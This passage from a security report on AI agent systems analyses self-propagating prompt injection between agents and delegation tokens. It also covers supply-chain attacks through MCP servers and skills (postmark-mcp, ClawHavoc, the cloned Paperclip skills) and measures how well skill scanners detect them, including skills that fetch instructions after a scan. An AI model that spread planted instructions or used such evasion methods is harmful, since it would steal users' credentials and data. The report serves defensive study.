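Truong-Le and colleagues also found little evidence on attacks between agents in their review of work up to July 2026. Only four of their 98 sources were in their search category for multi-agent attacks and propagation. The count partly reflects how they searched, but it is a reason to be cautious about general claims that larger teams of agents are safer or more dangerous.

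Whether a supervising agent helps probably depends on what it can see. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of altered payment requests (an invented figure). If a second reviewer also misses 30% and its errors are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% get past both. But two agents that read the same well-formed message are likely to miss the same frauds, and in the worst case 30% still get past both. A supervisor with access to the original email and a protected supplier register would add more protection than several supervisors that see only the handover.

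### Self-propagating injection

A false account number can pass from one agent to another without replicating itself. In a self-propagating attack, the planted text also makes the agent copy the text to a place where other agents will read it. Yang and colleagues call this the "viral agent loop" and compare it to a computer worm, except that it needs no vulnerability in the software's code.

The invoice agent could take part in such a loop if it also wrote to suppliers. It would read a planted instruction in one supplier's email, follow it, and include a copy in its replies to others. Any supplier's agent that read the reply could then pass the text on. Copies might also reach shared documents or an agent's memory, which would let the attack resume after the original conversation ended.

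Whether the attack spreads depends on how many further agents each infected agent infects on average. If m is the number of other agents that read its output, and q is the chance that each one follows and reproduces the text, then

R = m × q

With ten readers and a 5% chance for each, R is 0.5, and the attack tends to die out after infecting an average of two agents, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2). With a 15% chance, R is 1.5, and the number of infected agents can grow until there are no new targets or someone stops the attack.

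These numbers are invented, but they help relate laboratory results to the risk of an outbreak. To succeed in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack usually had to cause only one harmful action that the user didn't notice. A self-propagating attack must also get its text copied accurately enough to work on the next agent, and an agent that summarises what it reads may lose the instruction. But an agent that writes to a large mailing list can reach so many others that even a low success rate is enough for the attack to spread.

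Yang and colleagues built their account from existing research, including a 2024 study of "prompt infection" by Lee and Tiwari. Their account explains how an outbreak could happen but does not document one in ordinary use. Mohiuddin's agent-to-agent attacks were also demonstrations, which passed an instruction along but did not show that it could keep spreading. To show that an instruction had spread in ordinary use, investigators would need to find copies of the text in separate organisations and trace them to messages that agents wrote. It would not be enough to find that several companies had received the same malicious email from one sender.

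### Signatures and delegated authority

A digital signature can protect an agent card from tampering. The operator puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, and signs it with a private key. The client uses the matching public key to check that the card has not changed since it was signed. If an attacker copies the payment agent's card and alters the network address, the signature no longer matches. Signing is optional in A2A, although the protocol recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

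An attacker can also write a new card and sign it with their own key. The card can include the web address of the attacker's public key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The client therefore needs to know which keys belong to organisations it trusts. Ghumare likewise writes that after verifying a card's integrity, the client still has to decide whether to delegate work to the key's owner.

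Clients may receive more than one card from the same agent, for example a fuller version after logging in. The agent framework AG2 lets developers set a verifier that checks every card the client receives, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. But the signature covers only the card, so a trusted operator's agent can turn malicious while its card stays the same.

Message authentication lets the payment agent confirm that a signed request came from the clerk's agent and detect any change made on the way. In the forged-invoice case, however, the clerk's agent puts the thief's account number into the request before signing it, so the payment agent correctly verifies the signature. The signature proves that the clerk's agent sent the request, but not that the clerk wanted it or that the agent had good evidence for its contents. It would still help an investigator work out which agent introduced the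 false number.

To stop authority from growing, a system can issue a token that permits less at each handover. The clerk might authorise supplier payments of up to £10,000 that day. The clerk's agent would exchange that permission for a token covering one payment of £4,200 to one supplier, valid for ten minutes. If Aₖ is the set of actions allowed after handover k, the rule is

Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ

so no later agent can use the token to do something the clerk did not authorise. The token can also name the clerk and each agent that has handled the task, which preserves the origin of the request.

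Pillar Security recommends using limited-scope tokens at every handover, each tied to the agent's identity and the action it is taking. An Internet-Draft hosted by the IETF, the internet standards body, includes token exchange for sub-agents among its authorisation methods, but it is not an adopted standard. A2A can carry limited-scope tokens, but each receiving agent decides how to enforce those limits.

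The token would still authorise payment to the thief if the clerk's agent copied the account number into it from the invoice. As with MemLineage, the number would have to come from a protected supplier register.

The table applies these remedies to the four failures.

| Failure | Signed card | Authenticated message | Narrowing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised or misled agent sends a bad task | No effect | Identifies the sender | Limits the damage, but protects the account number only if it comes from an independent source |
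| An impostor poses as a known agent | Exposes a copied or altered card if the client knows the real key | Keeps out callers without valid credentials | Limits what an impostor can do with a stolen token |
| Authority grows or loses its origin | No effect | Identifies only the most recent sender | Stops the growth if each agent enforces the limits, and can record the origin |
| A hostile agent smuggles instructions into a session | Confirms the hostile agent's identity | Confirms who sent the instructions | No effect if it limits only the hostile agent |

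The last entry follows from Unit 42's share purchase. The research assistant got the financial assistant to use the financial assistant's existing trading permission, and never used one of its own. A token could have blocked the purchase only by restricting the financial assistant, for example by limiting it to reading information while it handled a request for news.

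## How malicious or vulnerable components enter agent systems

A narrow token limits what the payment agent can do, but the company still has to trust the software that parses the invoice, sends the emails and checks the token. Much of that software comes from people the company doesn't know. Developers often get MCP servers, skills and plugins from the same registries as ordinary packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the registries' old problems, including hijacked maintainer accounts and malicious uploads, also apply to agent components.

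Package registries were slow to build their defences. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, npm did not require a second login factor for its top packages until 2022, and it revoked its classic access tokens in December 2025, 15 years after npm launched. An MCP server on npm gets whatever protection npm provides, so SecureWorld overstates the problem when it says the agent ecosystem has none of npm's controls. The claim is closer to the truth for a skill that an agent copies from a new marketplace.

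### How agent components differ from ordinary packages

The developers of an ordinary program choose its libraries before release, so they can list them, check each one against a known fingerprint and scan the list for reported flaws. An agent, however, can pick up a new component in the middle of a task. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a trip to a conference in Berlin. It searches for hotels, finds a blog that advertises a corporate discount, and downloads the software library that the blog recommends. Nobody at the company could have reviewed the library in advance, because nobody knew the agent would use it.

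Plain text can also function like code, as the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder did. A scanner will find no malicious code in a skill's setup guide if the code stays on another machine until the agent fetches it.

The operator of a hosted MCP server can change its code as easily as its tool descriptions, without the customer installing anything. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vendor OX Security, in a study of open-source components, found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where outsiders could not verify the code. The magazine's summary is unclear about whether that share covers all the servers or only the suspicious ones. A company that approved a hosted invoice parser in March has no copy of that version to compare with the one running in April.

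### Discovery, implementation and invocation

Yang and colleagues divide the path from a request to an action into three stages. In discovery, the agent turns what it wants into the name of a tool. In implementation, the system turns that name into running code. In invocation, the agent uses the tool, which they write as

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

Here T is the tool, θ the arguments the agent supplies, and C the context in which the tool runs, including the tool's credentials and the files it can access. The call returns an output o and makes changes Δ in the outside world.

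Suppose the invoice agent receives a file that its parser can't open and looks for another parser. An attacker can make a malicious parser look like the best match, or exploit the model's mistakes. Models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. Research by Spracklen and others, cited by Yang and colleagues, shows that the same invented names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can predict and register them. An agent that tries to install one of these packages then gets the attacker's package, which may even work, instead of an error message.

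At the implementation stage, the agent has chosen the right name but gets the wrong code. The parser may work normally until a particular trigger appears, or the fault may be in one of its dependencies. Common package managers let packages run code during installation, so such an attack can succeed before the agent parses any invoices.

An attack at invocation can use a genuine tool running genuine code. Putting a thief's account number in an ordinary payment call is an attack on θ, and a payment agent with more bank access than it needs has too broad a C. Yang and colleagues count these as supply-chain attacks because they treat the documents an agent reads as supplies too. Under a narrower definition that includes only the parts used to build the system, the invoice is an input, and invocation is only when a bad component does its damage.

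The scheme comes from a review of earlier research, which made no new measurements, and it does not fit skills well. An agent finds a skill by its description and then reads the rest, and the instructions can take effect as soon as they are in the context. There may be no separate code to load. Still, the stages help to locate a failure. A parser can have the right name but contain unsafe code, and the agent may misuse it even if the code is safe.

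### Four cases

The table compares four incidents, drawing mainly on AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) and Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Snyk, Koi and Zenity all sell security products.

| Component | Entry point | Authority the attacker sought or gained | Duration | Confirmed harm |
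|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer extension, version 1.84.0 | The official code repository | Control of the user's own coding agent | Start unknown; AWS had withdrawn the version by 25 July 2025 | None, because the code failed to run |
| postmark-mcp, from version 1.0.16 | A package on npm that used a real company's name | A copy of every email sent through the server | At most about 8 days on npm in September 2025 | Stolen emails, number unknown |
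| 341 skills on ClawHub | Uploads to an open marketplace | Passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and files on the user's computer | About a week before an audit found them | Working malware, but no count of victims |
| Cloned Paperclip skills on skills.sh | Copies of genuine skills, altered later | Login keys and cloud credentials | 22 days in July and August 2026 | Working malware, but no count of victims |

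### Amazon Q: a compromised official extension

AWS publishes a Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, its AI coding assistant. AWS's build system held a GitHub access token with more permissions than it should have had. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Because AWS published this version itself, checking the publisher before installing would not have revealed the problem.

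Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the added code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. The attacker therefore planned to use an agent that the victim had already installed and given access to. Nudge Security describes the commands as a theoretical threat to users' files and cloud resources.

A syntax error in the attacker's code stopped it from working, and AWS says it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS replaced the token, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew the compromised version, 1.84.0, though it remained on machines where it was already installed. AWS's bulletin doesn't include the release date of 1.84.0, so the length of the exposure is unclear. The code had passed through the whole release process, so its failure is weak evidence that AWS's safeguards worked.

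### postmark-mcp: an impersonating package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server on npm called postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not put its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, which discovered the attack, the impostor copied the code from Postmark's real repository. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, also places the change in that version.

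Unlike tool poisoning, this attack did not use a deceptive tool description. The agent supplied the recipient, subject and text, and the server then added a hidden recipient and correctly reported that the email had been sent. A better-trained model would not have helped, because nothing the model read or wrote was suspicious. If an invoice agent had used this server to answer suppliers, every reply would also have gone to the hidden recipient.

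According to Snyk's timeline, the package's first version appeared on 15 September and its last on 17 September, so the fifteen good versions were released within about two days. The package was gone from npm by 25 September. Koi describes the case as a betrayal of trust built up over those fifteen versions and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months, but here the attacker probably benefited more from long-standing trust in Postmark's name than from the package's own record.

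Koi also estimated that the server leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It took 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20% were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations, and guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and one developer or automated system can download a package many times. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Postmark says the package stole users' emails, but none of these sources includes a count of the emails or people affected. Removing the package from npm did not affect installed copies, which would have kept leaking emails until their owners deleted them.

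### ClawHub: mass uploads to a marketplace

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates the first malicious uploads to 27–29 January 2026, with a larger wave by 1 February. Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

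The attackers chose subjects that would attract installs, or people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for handling YouTube videos, and 29 whose names imitated ClawHub. The skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program as a prerequisite, but the program was malware. On Apple computers, it belonged to a family of malware that criminals can rent by the month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

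This part of the attack would have worked without AI, since a person reading the documentation could install the helper by hand. The agent makes it worse because it may install the helper itself and holds more for an attacker to steal. Unit 42 points out that skills are not isolated from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any session in which the agent is logged in.

Six skills used other methods. Two contained a working market-search tool with a backdoor deep in its code that opened when the user ran an ordinary search, so a review limited to the installation steps would have missed it. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, which can contain credentials, to an outside site.

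OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. The campaign had spread to new categories, including fake security scanners.

### skills.sh: clones altered after gaining installs

The case of skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by the cloud company Vercel, combined impersonation with a rug pull. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still clean. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions to them. They were already trending that day, with 46,600 installs across six skills.

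The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Agent builders often split skills into files like this to save context space, but here it meant that anyone who read only the main file would miss the attack. Several of the skills also referred the agent to the one with the altered guide. An agent that followed the guide fetched and ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets.

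The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Outside researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills remained available for 22 days. The comparison is useful because the attacker and the stolen data were the same in both cases. However, the PyPI packages contained the data-stealing code, while the skills mostly contained directions to it, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of scanning the skills rather than a lack of scanning.

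Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the directory showed over 1.7 million installs. That total covers many related skills, and Vercel does not count unique users, so it may count one person several times. When Zenity ran the skills in a test environment, the malware collected credentials, but Zenity does not know how many users had theirs stolen. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Users who installed the Paperclip clones have to delete them by hand.

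### The dispute over MCP's local-launch interface

A component can be dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it. An MCP client can connect to a server over the internet, or it can start the server as a program on its own machine and exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, a method called STDIO. The client usually reads the command that starts the program from a settings file, so whoever controls that setting can decide what the machine runs.

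In April 2026 OX Security reported what it called a systemic flaw in MCP. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users supply the command for their own MCP server. Any command they entered ran on the machine hosting the application, even when no MCP server started. The researchers traced this behaviour to the official software kits for building on MCP. They say they then ran commands on live services belonging to six companies and made more than 30 reports to the makers of affected software.

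OX argues that a fix would do the most good in the official kits, because it would protect all the tens of thousands of developers who build on them. Few of these developers are security specialists, and OX thinks it unrealistic to expect each of them to discover the danger and guard against it.

Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability. A change to the settings file needs the user's explicit permission, and the user can refuse. LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used to connect to MCP, also told OX the behaviour was expected.

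Anthropic's argument is convincing for a program on someone's own laptop, because starting a local server means running a command, and a person who adds a server has asked for that. The argument is much weaker for a web application, where a stranger may enter the command and it runs on the machine of an operator who has approved nothing. SoftwareSeni's *How the OX Security Audit Exposed 7000 Plus MCP Servers* reports that more than 915 public installations of the agent-building tool LangFlow let anyone access their MCP settings without logging in. The developers of such an application have made a serious mistake, but when many teams make the same mistake with the same kit, the kit's design is partly to blame.

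getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental* lists four changes that OX proposed, and says Anthropic declined them all:

- start servers only from a fixed declaration, instead of an arbitrary command
- block high-risk programs
- make developers switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before they accept commands from outside
- require marketplaces to verify signed security declarations

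OX's own tests cast doubt on the proposal to restrict commands to a list of approved programs. Two products, Upsonic and Flowise, already did this, and OX got past both restrictions by giving an approved program harmful arguments. The labelled mode seems the most worthwhile proposal, since it would leave the feature intact and warn developers who had not realised what they were exposing. The marketplace proposal addresses a separate weakness. OX submitted a harmful test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

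The scale of the exposure is uncertain. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* puts affected downloads at more than 150 million in its title but at "50M+" in its key findings, which also list more than 200,000 exposed servers. Neither download figure measures how many systems an attacker could take over, because many applications never let an outsider set the command.

Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but developers remain responsible for securing their own code. SoftwareSeni lists separate vulnerability entries for individual products, including LiteLLM, GPT Researcher and Flowise, and puts the total at 14, whereas OX had reported ten.

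A similar disagreement about consent arose over Amazon Q. In June 2026 AWS disclosed that its coding plugins could automatically run commands from the settings files of a project a developer opened. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the developer first had to trust the project when prompted, whereas SC Media describes the commands as running without consent. Both descriptions can be fair, because a person who agrees to trust a folder may not realise that this allows whatever it contains to run. Despite the prompt, AWS accepted the flaw as a vulnerability and patched it, which is a stricter standard than Anthropic applied to STDIO, although the two flaws are not identical.

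### Skills that depend on other skills

Legitimate skills also send agents from one skill to another, as the Paperclip clones did. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mapped these connections across 1,434,046 skills. In June 2026, the team downloaded about 87% of the entries in a directory of public skills on GitHub. Their software searched each skill's text and code for the other skills, packages and outside services it relied on, then followed those links to further dependencies. In a test on 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 92% of the dependencies the software reported were correct, and it found 98% of those that existed.

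Jia and colleagues found that 36.60% of skills depend on something else.

| What the skill depends on directly | Share of all 1,434,046 skills |
|---|---|
| An outside service, such as an MCP server | 22.25% |
| A software package | 15.48% |
| Another skill | 8.92% |

Only 1.40% of skills have a field for declaring such dependencies. The rest mention them only in instructions or code, so a reviewer has to read everything to find them. In addition, 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other skill, usually one with different contents, so an agent that looks for a skill by name can get the wrong one even if no attacker has interfered.

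Most skills bring in few other components, but a few bring in a great many. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 names three other skills and no packages, yet through those three it brings in 1,938 components, 1,754 of them packages. Some groups of skills also refer to each other in circles, including a group of 140 about keeping Bitcoin safe. An agent that uses one skill in such a group may end up following instructions from any of the others.

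These links can keep a malicious component reachable after a marketplace removes it. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, one of the malicious skills from the ClawHub campaign, in another GitHub repository, where other skills could still lead to them. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp many months after it was removed from npm. That reference should now fail, unless someone has kept a copy or registers the name again.

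Jia and colleagues report that 3,413 skills depend on axios, a widely used package that attackers once compromised, and that 98.01% of these do so only through other components. This doesn't mean that 3,413 skills contain malware, because many of them install whichever version is current, which could be safe. The researchers also searched for risky patterns, such as commands that fetch and run remote code. For each pattern, 60% to 78% of the affected skills had it only through a dependency. The researchers treat these matches as reasons for an audit, not as confirmed flaws.

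Skills can also affect one another without any written reference between them. *CoSA* (2026) notes that agents often combine several skills in one task, so an action from one skill can depend on an earlier action from another. It examines how these dependencies change when someone adds a skill to the agent's collection while the task stays the same. A map of written references can't show these effects, because they depend on which skills the agent combines.

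### How common the problem is

Published estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to more than a third, mainly because they measure different things. The table gives the denominator for each. The Snyk figures come second-hand from IT168's *Agent安全危机，瑞数信息击破“致命三要素”* (2026) and Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*.

| Study | Denominator | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
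| Koi, early February 2026 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills found so far | 824 (at most 7.7%) |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 public skills | Any security issue | 36.8% |
| | The same 3,984 skills | A critical issue | 13.4% |
| | The same 3,984 skills | Confirmed malicious skills | 76 (1.9%) |
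| OX Security, November 2026 | Flagged MCP servers, number not given, from a study of 542,207 components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% |
| | Flagged skills, number not given, from the same study | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% |
| Jia and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,434,046 skills from GitHub | Links to a skill already reported as malicious | 194 (0.014%) |

Koi's 11.9% figure comes from an audit of ClawHub during an attack. Without the 335 skills from the main campaign, the audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%. Unit 42 cites a finding by the security firm Bitdefender that about 17% of the ClawHub skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious code, while Straiker, another vendor, found that about 5% were malicious or in a dangerous grey area. Differences in the date of the count and the definition of "malicious" could easily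 explain much of this variation.

Most of the skills in Snyk's 36.8% are carelessly or badly made. For example, Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that 283 of the 3,984 skills exposed passwords or access keys, which an honest author can do by accident. The audit confirmed 76 skills as malicious. Obot's figure of "1,467 malicious payloads" from the same audit is almost certainly the number of skills with any issue, since 1,467 is 36.8% of 3,984.

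Infosecurity Magazine reports that the firm OX analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026, and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged. The magazine does not give the number of servers flagged, so the share of all MCP servers with these problems could be far below 22%. The study is more useful for showing the form that attacks take. Of the flagged MCP servers, 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them, compared with none of the flagged skills.

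OX also found that 82%, apparently of the flagged MCP servers, were malicious in the first version it saw. This suggests that rug pulls such as postmark-mcp are less common than components that are harmful from the start. However, OX may have missed earlier, clean versions, which would make rug pulls look rarer than they are.

Jia and colleagues' figure is so low partly because they looked only for malicious skills that others had already reported, across a far larger collection. In their table, 26 of the 194 affected skills inherit a malicious signal purely through dependencies. That is about 0.002% of all the skills they studied, but their text gives it as about 13.40% of skills, which can be misread as a share of the whole collection.

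Commercial interests affect what gets counted. Koi offered a tool for checking skills in the same post as its audit, and Zenity (2026) launched a scanning service alongside its findings. These interests are a reason to trust the companies' counts of named components more than their estimates of victims, but not a reason to reject their evidence. Koi listed every skill it had judged malicious, and Vercel and GitHub acted on Zenity's report.

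None of these studies weights components by use, so they can't show how likely a particular install is to be harmful. A marketplace might contain thousands of malicious skills that nobody downloads, or a single one near the top of its trending list. The Paperclip clones would barely affect a percentage calculated across all skills, yet their install counters passed 1.7 million.

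## Checking components before and after installation

A company choosing an invoice parser has to check the parser itself, because such percentages can't show whether a particular one is safe. It also has to keep checking after it approves the parser, because components can change. The table lists seven controls in roughly the order they apply.

| Control | What someone checks | Attack it can stop | What it leaves open |
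|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Who controls the account, domain or key behind the component | A stranger using a known company's name, as with postmark-mcp | A genuine publisher whose systems an attacker has entered, as with Amazon Q |
| Registry review | Whether the submitted version meets the marketplace's rules | Known malware and banned uses | Anything that changes after the review |
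| Scanning | Whether the text or code looks like an attack | Attacks that the scanner's rules or model recognise | Unfamiliar attacks, and content kept outside the package |
| Signing | Whether the files are the ones the key's holder signed | Changes made between the publisher and the user | Harmful files that the publisher signed |
| Pinning | Whether the installed files match the approved version | A later malicious release | Flaws in the approved version, and anything it fetches |
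| Inventory | Which components and versions the company runs | None directly, but it speeds up removal | Components nobody listed |
| Monitoring for change | Whether a file, version or tool description has changed | A rug pull | A component that was harmful from the start |

### Publisher identity and registry review

Identity checks work best against impersonators. Anyone who asked Postmark about postmark-mcp would have learned that the company had not published it. These checks help much less when an attacker takes over a genuine component, because it keeps its old name and good reputation. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, a security firm that sells its own marketplace for agent add-ons, reports that hijackers had taken over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, and that these skills had reached 134,000 agents.

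A known and honest publisher can also release a risky skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It performed its stated function, but it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear access control, and its documentation didn't properly disclose this.

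Marketplaces differ in how much they review skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the three-stage scheme) lists no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files. ClawHub runs several scanners on each skill, then a language model classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious based on the scanners' findings and the skill's provenance and moderation history.

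On 31 May 2026, 61.9% of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' snapshot of ClawHub were rated clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should look more closely before trusting the skill, so users are left to judge more than a third of the catalogue themselves. In 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on the other evidence. This suggests that a publisher's record is worth considering even when the scans are clean, but the verdicts have no human labels to show how many were right.

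A review also covers only what is visible at the time. In June 2026 AIR tested this with a harmless skill that it promoted through a popular marketplace and an Instagram ad. Every scanner the firm tried marked the skill safe, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that the skill pointed agents to an outside web address whose content AIR could change after the scan.

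By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The test collected each user's email address, which does not amount to having "seized control" of the agents, as the company later claimed. The weakness is still real, because an agent that takes instructions from a changeable page will follow whatever the page contains that day. A marketplace could reject skills that load instructions from elsewhere, or require authors to include the instructions in the package. It couldn't ban all outside connections, since more than a fifth of the skills that Jia and colleagues mapped depend on an outside service.

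### How well skill scanners work

Some scanners apply fixed rules, such as looking for commands that download and run a program. Others give a skill to a language model and ask whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose. Antivirus services compare bundled files with known malware. Any of these methods can be evaluated by the share of malicious skills it detects and the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags.

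Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. (Their abstract gives a total of 1,147, but these counts add up to 1,477.) They checked the labels of the real-world skills by hand. The table gives some of the results.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 85.1% | 50.4% |
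| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

The first row covers only part of ClawHub's process and counts only skills that the rules rated malicious. Skill-vetter, a community tool that no marketplace had adopted, had the best overall balance. Changing its language model from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 improved detection only slightly and raised false alarms almost fivefold, so judging a scanner's performance requires knowing which model it uses.

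Even the best result produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious (an invented figure). A scanner with skill-vetter's rates would catch 93 of the 100 malicious skills and flag about 624 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious would be

93 / (93 + 624) ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would lose hundreds of useful ones, and seven malicious skills would still get through.

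Real skills were harder to judge than ones researchers had written for a benchmark. In one collection of real skills, Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of the 157 listed as malicious. Some of the rest were harmless but looked suspicious enough to fool the earlier researchers. On this collection, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower it.

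The team also found that most of the attacks missed by rule-only scanners were ones that no rule covered, including many written in ordinary prose. Scanners that used a language model detected the malicious behaviour in 934 of their 1,243 misses, or about 75%, but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it on review. (A skill that got past several models counts more than once.) Rating severity more accurately might therefore help more than adding to the list of things to look for. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's prompts along these lines, its average F1 score rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

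False alarms often came from treating a sensitive action as a hostile one. Access to credentials or local settings accounted for 36% of the findings behind these false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent its access key to the phone service, which had issued the key for that purpose. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports the same problem from a publisher's side. Eight of the library's 11 skills with a critical finding matched this known pattern of false alarm. But a scanner can't ignore credential access, because many malicious skills steal credentials. It has to check whose key the skill is reading and where the key goes.

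Results for a single tool also vary widely between studies. Cisco's scanner, without a language model, detected 36.1% of malicious skills in the test above. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) it detected 91% (73 of 80) but also flagged 55% of harmless skills (33 of 60). In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) a locally run version detected 6.5% and flagged 0.4% of harmless skills. The studies used different skills and different rules for turning the scanner's output into a verdict. Yang and colleagues counted only findings rated high or critical, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* used a threshold for the number of alerts, chosen on a separate set of skills. Adding a language model helped a great deal in the test above, but in *The Devil Wears Markdown* detection fell to 85% and false alarms rose to 67%.

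Results from developers' tests of their own scanners should be read with particular caution. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces a scanner called SkillFortify, which detected 250 of 270 malicious skills in its own benchmark and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, it detected 55.3% of malicious skills and flagged 42.1% of harmless ones. The SkillFortify researchers acknowledge that the scanner raised no false alarms in their own benchmark partly because they generated the harmless skills to contain no malicious behaviour. Real skills that handle passwords or install software are much harder to confirm as harmless.

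### Why scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the ClawHub snapshot: a set of fixed rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three.

The fixed rules flagged 4,434 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Both flagged 3,511 of the same skills. That is more than the roughly 2,160 expected if they had flagged skills independently, but still a small share of the skills that at least one of them flagged.

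The scanners check different things. VirusTotal examines bundled files and flagged 72.8% of the skills with a malicious verdict. SkillSpector, as ClawHub used it, mainly examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. It flagged only 6.8% of the skills with a malicious verdict but 75.3% of those rated suspicious. SkillSpector may flag a skill that openly requests broad access to a mailbox, even if the skill contains nothing for an antivirus engine to find.

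Different coverage explains part of the disagreement between scanners, but the hand-checked tests above also found many plain errors. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, are therefore too generous in concluding that the disagreement doesn't reflect deficiencies in the scanners. *After the Party* (2026) found a similar pattern on 61,990 ClawHub listings, where at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 and all three flagged 446. It also audited a sample against a reference standard and estimated that about 24% of the listings no scanner had flagged deserved a flag.

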